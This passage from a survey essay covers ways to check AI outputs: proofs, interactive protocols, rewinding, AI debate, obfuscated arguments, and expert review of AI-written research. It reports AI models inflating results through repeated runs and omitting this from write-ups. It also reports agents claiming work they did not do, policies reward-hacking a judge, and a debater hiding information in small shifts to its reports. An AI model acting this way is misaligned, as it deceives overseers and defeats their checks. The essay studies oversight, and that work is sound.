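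Such a certificate can only support a claim about a precisely defined computation. Running a neural network is such a computation, so a company can prove that a particular model gave a particular answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) calls this a "proof of inference". It would stop a company from secretly substituting a cheaper model, but it would not show that the model's answer was correct. According to *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), research on verifiable machine learning has mostly focused on proving that such computations were done correctly and has seldom offered statistical guarantees about the models themselves.

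The producer must also be able to build the certificate, which usually takes much more work than the computation itself. An AI system that reaches a correct answer by something like intuition may have no record of steps to encode in the certificate.

### Training models to prove their answers

A model that gets 90% of algebra questions right may still be wrong about the one a student has just asked. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier, written by people, that the answer is right. The verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, whatever the question and whatever produced the answer, so the student is protected on this particular question. Training affects only how often the model convinces the verifier. If the verifier accepts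 a fraction β of the model's answers, then at least a fraction β − s of them are correct.

Their experiment used greatest common divisors of numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the certificate is the pair −1 and 3, because 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier only has to confirm the sum and check that 6 divides both numbers. It needs no random questions and never accepts a wrong answer.

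| Training of a small language model | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Answering correctly and proving the answer turned out to be quite different skills. A user who accepted only proved answers from the second model in the table would reject 38.5% of its output even though that output was correct. For the last model, the figure is 2.6%.

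The approach requires a sound verifier for the task to exist already. Greatest common divisors hardly need a verifier, since Euclid's algorithm computes them quickly and exactly. Formal mathematics is a better use, and Amit and colleagues point out that AI systems that write Lean proofs fit their definition, with Lean as the verifier. Their own method needs a separately trained model for each skill.

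Developers can try to train a verifier when nobody can write one. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name *prover–verifier games*, and in 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models. They trained a small model to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from wrong ones. They also trained a larger model to write the solutions, sometimes rewarding it for correct solutions that convinced the small model and sometimes for wrong ones that did. Kirchner and colleagues report that this training also made the solutions easier for people to check when they were short of time.

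This is useful, but it gives nothing like Freivalds's guarantee. The trained verifier resists the tricks that came up during training, but a more capable producer may find others, which was Wentworth's worry. Training also needs problems with known answers, so the method assumes that a verifier trained on those can handle unsolved problems.

### When a person asks the questions

In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a person questions an AI system until the evidence crosses a threshold. The evidence from each check depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes with probability at most

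q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. If the person accepts a claim only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its answers as it goes.

For Freivalds's test, q is 1/2. If the person checking makes no mistakes, each pass doubles the evidence that the answer is correct, and five passes multiply it by 32, enough for a δ of 5%. If the person carries out only 90% of checks correctly, each pass multiplies the evidence by about 1.8, so six are needed. The chance of carrying out all six correctly is only 53%, so the protocol can guarantee a correct answer no more than a 53% chance of being accepted.

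Random checks work much less well on a conference timetable, because nothing spreads an error across the requirements. With 100 requirements, a 90% reliable organiser who draws them at random needs 332 passed checks to reach the same threshold. If the organiser spends four-fifths of the checks on whatever looks suspicious, the number rises to 1,663. Going through all 100 requirements once would be far quicker.

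Zhang and colleagues also compare five rounds of Freivalds's test with directly multiplying two 20 by 20 matrices, assuming a person puts the same total effort into each. Under their assumptions about mental load, the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3% with the random test and 6.2% with direct multiplication. But if direct multiplication is only half as demanding as they assume, its limit falls to 3.4%, and it accepts correct products more reliably than the random test. Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out either procedure.

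Their experiments used a second AI model in place of the person. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. Haiku accepted 101 of 151 correct first answers without a change, and 7 of 47 wrong ones. When the same pair was tested on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted a larger share of the wrong first answers (32%) than of the correct ones (25%). In another test on the science questions, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, and it succeeded in 12 of 198 cases. When they also told it that the verifier was a smaller model, it succeeded in 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

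Haiku chose its own questions, and none had a known chance of exposing an error, so the theorem did not apply. This is the main obstacle to using the protocol on ordinary arguments. The protocol needs a value of q that holds against every strategy the AI system might use, and nobody knows how to calculate one for a scientific or legal argument.

### Rewinding the AI system

Some tasks mix computation with judgements that no equation describes. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records to decide which laws it has broken. They treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers yes or no. The task then becomes a computation that sends the oracle many questions and combines the answers.

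No efficient method can verify every computation of this kind, because one answer among millions might decide the result. Guan and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Random sampling then works, because if the AI system has combined the answers correctly and the result is still wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers it reported must be false. If ε is 0.3, a checker who asks the oracle 80 randomly chosen questions again has less than a one in two trillion chance of missing all the false answers. Combining the answers is an ordinary computation, so the checker can verify it by reading a few places in an encoded record of it.

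The AI system still has to fix that record before the checker reveals which places it will read. The checker uses its control of the computer running the system instead of asking for a cryptographic fingerprint. Once the record is fixed, the checker saves the system's state, asks about one place, restores the saved state and asks about another. The restored state contains no trace of the earlier question, so the system can't adjust one answer to fit the next.

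A correct result with honest answers always passes. A wrong one passes a single run with probability at most 1/3, even if the AI system has unlimited computing power, and ten runs reduce this to less than one in 59,000. The method doesn't need AI debate's assumption that one of two opposed systems argues for the truth. It also avoids cryptography, which rests on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. AI is increasing the scrutiny of these assumptions, and Guan and colleagues question whether it is wise to rely on them to oversee AI. Dropping the fingerprints also saves time. In a test on an ordinary computation, the producer ran about twice as fast as in a leading cryptographic system.

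In the main experiment, the oracle was a small image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels and is right 59% of the time. The computation took a majority vote over many of these guesses. As the number of guesses grew from 256 to 67 million, the checker's questions to the oracle stayed between 74 and 80. At the largest size, the checker took about an eighth as long as the full vote, and the producer took almost 60 times as long. This confirms that the amount of work grows as the theory predicts, but nobody needs the method for this task because, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, a checker could estimate the majority with about as many questions to the oracle and no help from the producer.

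Rewinding works only if it erases everything the AI system could have learned from earlier questions. If an agent can leave itself a note in a file outside the saved state, it could use the note to coordinate its answers, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Developers can prevent this by isolating the machine. They have much less control over whether a task is robust, and the company-records example may well not be. If a single email proves that the company broke the law, one false answer about that email changes the verdict, and a checker would have to go through nearly all the records to be confident of catching the false answer.

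## AI debate about claims too large to read

If an AI system overlooks the one email that proves a company broke the law, a second system rewarded for exposing mistakes could quote that email, and a person could read it in a minute. AI debate uses an opponent in this way to direct a person's limited time to the passage that matters. It is a form of *scalable oversight*, in which a weaker judge evaluates the work of a more capable AI system. Many of these methods decompose the work into pieces, and the judge looks at only a few of them.

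### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to an AI model and combines the answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer by itself. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a person answering questions with help from a model M, and each round trains M to imitate Amp(M). The improved model can handle larger pieces, so the person can take on harder questions in the next round.

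On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes said the second round produces a model that imitates a tree of helpers two levels deep. If every question splits in two, twenty rounds produce a model that imitates a tree with about a million small questions at the bottom. Christiano and colleagues showed that the method can learn complex behaviour on algorithmic tasks. But someone who receives an answer from the final model would have to work through the tree to tell whether the answer matches what the tree would have produced.

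### Arguing about one branch

In a debate, the judge follows a single path down the tree, and an opponent helps to choose it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose that two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested for each setting.

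"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped before Bob's last reply would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. The debate stays short because neither of them lists everything there is to say about beaches and weather.

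Counting primes shows how much work debate can save. There are 82,025 primes among the 1,048,576 whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575. Suppose Alice says there are 82,026. She has to give a separate count for each half of the range, and says 43,390 for the lower half and 38,636 for the upper. These add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of the two counts is false too. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 38,635 primes, so he disputes her count for it. Alice splits the upper half in two, and Bob again picks a part with a false count. After 20 choices a single number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime and finds that Alice was wrong about it.

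The judge has checked 20 additions and one number out of a million. If Alice had given the true total, she could have told the truth at every step, and Bob could not have won. The same procedure works for any claim that can be split in two 20 times, as long as a false claim always has a false part and Bob can find it.

Irving and colleagues put this in terms of complexity theory by replacing the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. A single adviser who supplies a certificate lets the judge settle questions in NP. In a debate about a question q, Alice needs a statement x₀ that survives every reply x₁ that Bob could make, then a further statement that survives his next reply, and so on:

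∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

A debate can settle every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory (the class PSPACE) if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question. Shamir's single-prover proofs reach the same class, but they need every step to be an equation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the single-prover theorem fails for computations that consult a black box such as human judgement. Debate can still work for these computations because its last step can be a person's verdict.

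The PSPACE result assumes optimal play, meaning that both debaters make the best possible move, however much computation it takes to find. Bob can quickly count the primes below a million, but for 200-digit numbers, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10¹⁰⁰ steps, so he could not tell which half of Alice's count was false.

### Mistakes that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems, such as what happens to a floating iceberg. They had improved the rules to stop debaters from being evasive or exploiting ambiguous words. But they found that a dishonest debater could often deliberately build an argument that both sides knew was flawed, without either knowing where the flaw was. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem and had no solution.

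Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible divisors up to its square root into two ranges and says that neither contains a divisor. Bob can quickly prove that the number is not prime, but his test doesn't reveal a divisor. If he can't factor the number, he knows that one range must contain a divisor but not which one. As the ranges are split further, he would have to guess right about a thousand times in a row to reach it.

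Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that his test is far easier than factoring. They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true. Alice then applies a version of the trick to each assertion, producing four assertions, then eight, still with only one false. After 20 rounds the false one is hidden among about a million, and a debate that follows Bob's guesses is no better than checking one assertion at random.

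The problem also affects long honest arguments. A dishonest Bob can say that Alice's argument contains a mistake he can't locate, which is exactly what an honest Bob would say about an obfuscated argument. In both cases, any step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct. In the physics debates, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

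They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. Debate between realistic debaters therefore loses most of its theoretical advantage over a single adviser. The judge can rely on an argument if it is short enough for the debaters to search completely, or if only many mistakes would make it fail. Amplification has the same problem, because a tree of questions that includes some the model can't answer looks sound until somebody goes through all of it.

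### Two ways around obfuscation

One solution is *doubly-efficient debate*, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. One debater, Alice, writes out all her reasoning in steps that a person could judge. The other, Bob, points to a wrong step, and the person checks only that step. The paper's example is a long contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. For a computation that takes T steps and uses S units of memory, the debaters' work grows as T log T and the judge's as S log T. The number of questions put to people stays fixed, however long the computation is. The honest debater wins even if the other has unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved a version for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next, and formalized its main theorem in Lean.

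Obfuscation fails here because Bob no longer has to guess where the mistake is. But the record can be enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's computation may be short while the version a person could judge is too long to produce. If the number of steps in the readable version were the square of the number the system took, a million-step computation would need a trillion readable steps. For a program like Bun, Alice would have to explain how and why every part of half a million lines of code works.

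Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the branching and change Bob's job. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. He doesn't have to find a mistake.
3. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further.
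4. At the bottom, a person judges one small claim. In every round Alice gains if she has correctly identified the direction of Bob's error, and Bob loses the same amount.

Suppose one of the ten subclaims in Alice's argument is false, but nobody can find it. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, his error shrinks to one point, so she gains almost nothing from the obfuscation.

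Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average score using not too much more computing power than she has. This soundness result holds for any argument Alice makes. The completeness result, that an honest Alice can win, requires her argument to be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small.

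One example is a drug that 400 of 600 published studies support. The majority disappears only if at least 100 of those 400 are wrong. If a random 100 are wrong, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to fall, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any one of its q parts fails has a ρ of q. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim.

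Stability matters a great deal in a deep tree. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. If claims split in two at each of 20 levels and every part has to be true, ρ is 2 and the guaranteed score is about one two-millionth. Bob's errors have to be smaller than that for the scores to separate honest from dishonest answers, and the bound on his work grows with the inverse square of the error, which here is a factor of more than four trillion. Checking all of the roughly one million smallest claims would take less work. The theorem is therefore no use for the long chains of reasoning in which obfuscation is easiest.

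The original version of the theorem was also wrong. It defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and three researchers who later joined the project found the error and repaired the proof. The current version dates from July 2026. The protocol has had little practical testing. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou built the first complete version of it with trained language models and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

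### Do judges do better?

In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two systems that saw the whole image revealed those pixels to support rival answers. Irving and colleagues report that the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Neither system could fake a pixel, so the judge could trust the pixels they revealed.

The first clear success with people also depended on evidence that the debaters held and could not forge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, many from New York University's debate team, argued about science fiction stories that the judge had not read. Each debater defended one of two answers and could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. They were right 74% of the time in *consultancy*, where they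 questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debates were also about a third shorter. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after a debate, the honest side overlooked an important argument or quotation, which better debaters might not do. But with GPT-4 as the debater, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who could not see the text under debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) write in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage over consultancy weakens when the judge can also read the text. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images in 2024, mostly with nothing hidden from the judge, and found smaller gains or none. Some of the early success therefore came from the debaters finding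 the relevant passage for the judge, which a search tool might also have done.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of that model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The table shows gains in percentage points on a score that weights recognising correct and incorrect solutions equally.

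| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |

The last two differences could easily be chance. A debater that is better than the judge at solving the problems is evidently not enough, since the last pair has a wider gap in ability than the first. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked less once there was a critic and merely summarised what the critic said. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and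 Goyal, June 2026) added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge needs some minimum level of ability.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. The method is therefore inexpensive to run, but the experiment provides no evidence for the long process the theory describes, in which debaters work down a tree of claims. One good objection to a visible answer is closer to the code review in the previous sections than to a dispute that narrows a million claims down to one.

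### Training with debate

The original proposal was mainly about training. If an opponent attacks a system's answers during training, the system should learn to give answers that survive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success with this method on reading questions. The strongest evidence so far comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics. A weaker Gemini model judged its solutions and decided its reward. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

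Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as *reward hacking*. The judge accepted more and more of its solutions while fewer of them were right. When the same model also played a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then stayed high as training continued. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%. The stability is more useful than the small two-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

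But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether the solution was right or wrong. The researchers had to limit its objections to 150 words, and they acknowledge that this can prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections, although the proposed solutions still improved.

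To approximate training with less computation, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each of 28 hard problems and used a weak judge's scores to choose which to keep. On programming problems, choosing by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. On proofs in Lean, adding a further rebuttal made the results worse. Selecting the most persuasive criticisms as well as the most persuasive solutions had no measurable effect, though noise in the test could have hidden a small one. The theory relies on both debaters improving each other through competition, and there is little sign of this so far.

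### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. It had 507 participants and used debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on ten unfamiliar topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

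These people started below the 50% expected from guessing, so about half of the improvement only brought them up to that level. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the increase there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges in a weighted vote worked better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results with AI judges were inconsistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance. In an earlier test on disputed claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges imitating people with specific backgrounds and beliefs did better than the people themselves, 78.5% against 70.1%. Developers who want to replace human judges with cheaper AI ones therefore have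 to test each judge on the kind of question it will decide.

Style also affects people's verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or put more emphasis on whatever the reader had heard first. Among 369 people, this moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The experiment was too small to show which technique worked. The researchers also kept only rewrites that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so rewrites not selected this way may have less effect. If training rewards debaters for winning, however, it will also select for styles that sway judges.

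### Truthful debaters can still steer a judge

A debate that ends with the right verdict can still influence what the judge believes about something else. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only true evidence, while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict about safety but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

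Their theorem concerns a version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability at each of T steps. Her reports are estimates, so the rules have to tolerate small errors, and Alice can use this tolerance to send a message. She shifts every report up by a small amount Δ if the answer to some hidden question is yes, and down by Δ if it is no. If Δ is small enough, Bob has no grounds to object, and her chance of winning hardly changes. The information her reports reveal about the answer grows in proportion to Δ²T, until the judge could work it out.

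Suppose each step is close to a coin toss and Alice shifts its probability by one percentage point. Over 100 steps, chance alone moves the average by about five points, so her shift is hard to distinguish from chance. Over 10,000 steps, chance moves the average by only about half a point, so her shift is easy to detect. A long debate therefore gives Alice more room to do this, although debate was supposed to make length manageable.

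Holland and colleagues prove that the information is available to the judge, but not that it changes the judge's mind. Experiments like that of Liu and colleagues could test whether people absorb a slant of this kind. Holland and colleagues also offer a partial remedy, which lets Bob object to a run of reports that all lean the same way. Looking at 10,000 steps together exposes a lean one-tenth as large as 100 steps would, but gives the judge more work. This blocks constant shifts like those in the theorem, but Alice could still choose which true things to mention.

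### What a verdict would justify

In the 2018 proposal, debate takes place only during training, so a user who receives an answer is relying on the system's track record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could also run the debate after deployment, with no person involved, and trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. This at least examines the answer the user receives. But the guarantee of prover–estimator debate holds only on average over the kinds of question used in training, so a debate-trained system could be right on 99% of questions and wrong on every question of some rare kind.

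As with a search for security holes, anyone can confirm a mistake that Bob finds, but if he finds nothing, the judge learns only that a system with his abilities looked and found none. That is useful evidence if Bob has read every page of the company's records and would recognise a violation, but much weaker if he is a copy of Alice and has the same blind spots, as the AI reviewers of Bun's code may have had.

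Debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings of Elasky and colleagues. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and a judge without a critic accepts every correct answer and 40% of wrong ones. By the first section's formula, using the accepted answers is worthwhile as long as an error does less than 22.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If a critic lowers the 40% to 30%, the limit rises to 30 times. This would justify relying on debate where mistakes are more harmful, such as a faulty change to a program that its developers can roll back. It would not justify using debate alone to approve something whose failure would do thousands of times more harm than its success would do good.

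A debate verdict is most reliable when the dispute comes down to something the judge can confirm, such as which version of a software library a company has installed, or when the conclusion would still hold if the argument contained several mistakes. It is a poor basis for accepting a plan in which all million steps must be right. Debate also fails for knowledge that doesn't come from an argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justifiably confident in conclusions they could not defend to a layperson step by step. An AI model trained on the results of thousands of drug trials might correctly predict that a new drug will fail, and still lose the debate to an opponent with a tidy explanation of why it should work.

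## AI research that only experts can judge

A trial can show whether a prediction that a drug will fail was right, but much research never gets so clear an answer. A program can confirm that an experiment ran and that the figures in a paper match its output, but there is no agreed specification for a worthwhile question, a fair test or a real advance. Experts in the field have to judge these, and their time is scarce. In 2026 two groups gave AI systems open-ended research problems and examined the results closely.

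### Inventing a training method

The research organisation Epoch AI asked two AI models to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model, a problem where results can be measured numerically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a technique from a recent human paper, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen the human paper. Each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the processors that train AI models, and no internet access.

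On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain over an existing method. But Sol's method slowed training considerably, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

Both models had inflated their scores by repeating almost identical training runs. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This can produce a large apparent gain. If a method is no better than the baseline and its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of twenty runs will beat the baseline by about 1.9 points on average.

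Researchers had to check every result, which Owen and Bye say undercuts the value of using AI for research. Some of the faults could have been caught using computer time instead of expert time. If a method was useless, rerunning the chosen version once with a new random seed would, on average, show no gain. Timing the training would have revealed that it was slower. The exaggerated novelty was harder to catch because the write-ups contained few direct falsehoods. They described the methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them, so noticing the exaggeration required knowing that work or reading the models' reasoning.

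A score is also misleading when a model has memorised the answer. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, got the best result by partly rebuilding the human technique, which it had evidently memorised, and its output did not identify the source. An automated check of the score alone would have counted the result as Astra's discovery.

### Two unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that have no numeric score to improve. The questions were the central ones from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new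 data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and GPU time. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

The agents did all of the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the alarm project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of the $3,000.

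Unlike Epoch's researchers, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. A repeat of the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers to the questions and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the team released the reviews, and the faults they describe are specific enough for other experts to assess.

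Each review took an expert days, so the study covered only two papers. The experts had already spent months on the same questions. AI reviews were far cheaper. The agents could use two free reviewing tools and one that cost $60 a paper, and could also start a separate copy of the model that was given only the finished paper.

| Reviewer | Personality paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy of the model | Rejected in all 4 rounds | Rejected in all 10 rounds |
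| Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free tool | Accepted twice | Accepted twice |
| Author of the original paper | Rejected (2 out of 6) | Rejected (1 out of 6) |

The copy of the model raised many of the experts' objections, including that a few failed signals do not show that every signal fails. So an easy check would have caught the main faults, but only if the user had chosen the copy, because the Stanford tool would have let both papers through. The copy also buried the serious objections among minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Because both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the stricter reviewer would accept a good paper or reject everything, like the organiser in the first section.

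Better models still need such reviews. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried those two models and four others on its staff's tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Writing down the standard in advance

Experts can save time by deciding what they want before they see any results. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. The scientists produced 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine AI agents attempted each problem, and an AI grader checked the resulting 135 papers against the conditions.

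No paper met the scientists' full standard. The grader failed 114 papers on integrity, most often because a paper did not match its code, reported numbers that contradicted the records, or claimed work the agent had not done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing the integrity check.

Grading took about 63 hours in all, or 28 minutes per paper. If an expert review takes two days, reviewing all 135 papers would take 270 days, while reviewing only the 21 that passed the integrity check would take 42. That saving is worthwhile even if the grader can't identify good science.

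To test how much the grader can recognise, Lee and colleagues had the scientists review some of the papers. The grader's judgements matched all 41 of theirs about whether a paper had met its stated goal. They also matched about 80% of the weaknesses the scientists would raise as journal reviewers and 69% of their comments on scientific quality and impact, counting only points that the written conditions covered. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it motivated the new method. The grader had rated the same discussion as substantive because it included the comparisons. As with the AI reviewers in the NeurIPS study, nobody knows how the grader would rate a paper that deserved to pass, because it was never given one.

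Automated checkers are improving quickly at finding definite mistakes. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested them on economics papers that evaluate government policies. For papers with a single error, the share of errors that the best model found rose from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. That figure doesn't count false alarms, and it covers only kinds of error that the researchers had listed. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents wrote and reviewed one another's studies. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas.

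A checker also has to read what it is checking. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user. In runs with such misleading reports, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in complete runs. A simple program can detect unopened files by comparing the list of files with the record of what the agent opened.

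### Which research can people evaluate?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate has a number to improve, as in Epoch's experiment. Ordinary empirical science is harder because experiments provide feedback that people have to interpret. Conceptual work is the hardest because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. An argument that some future AI system would have reason to deceive its makers is conceptual, since nobody can yet experiment on that system.

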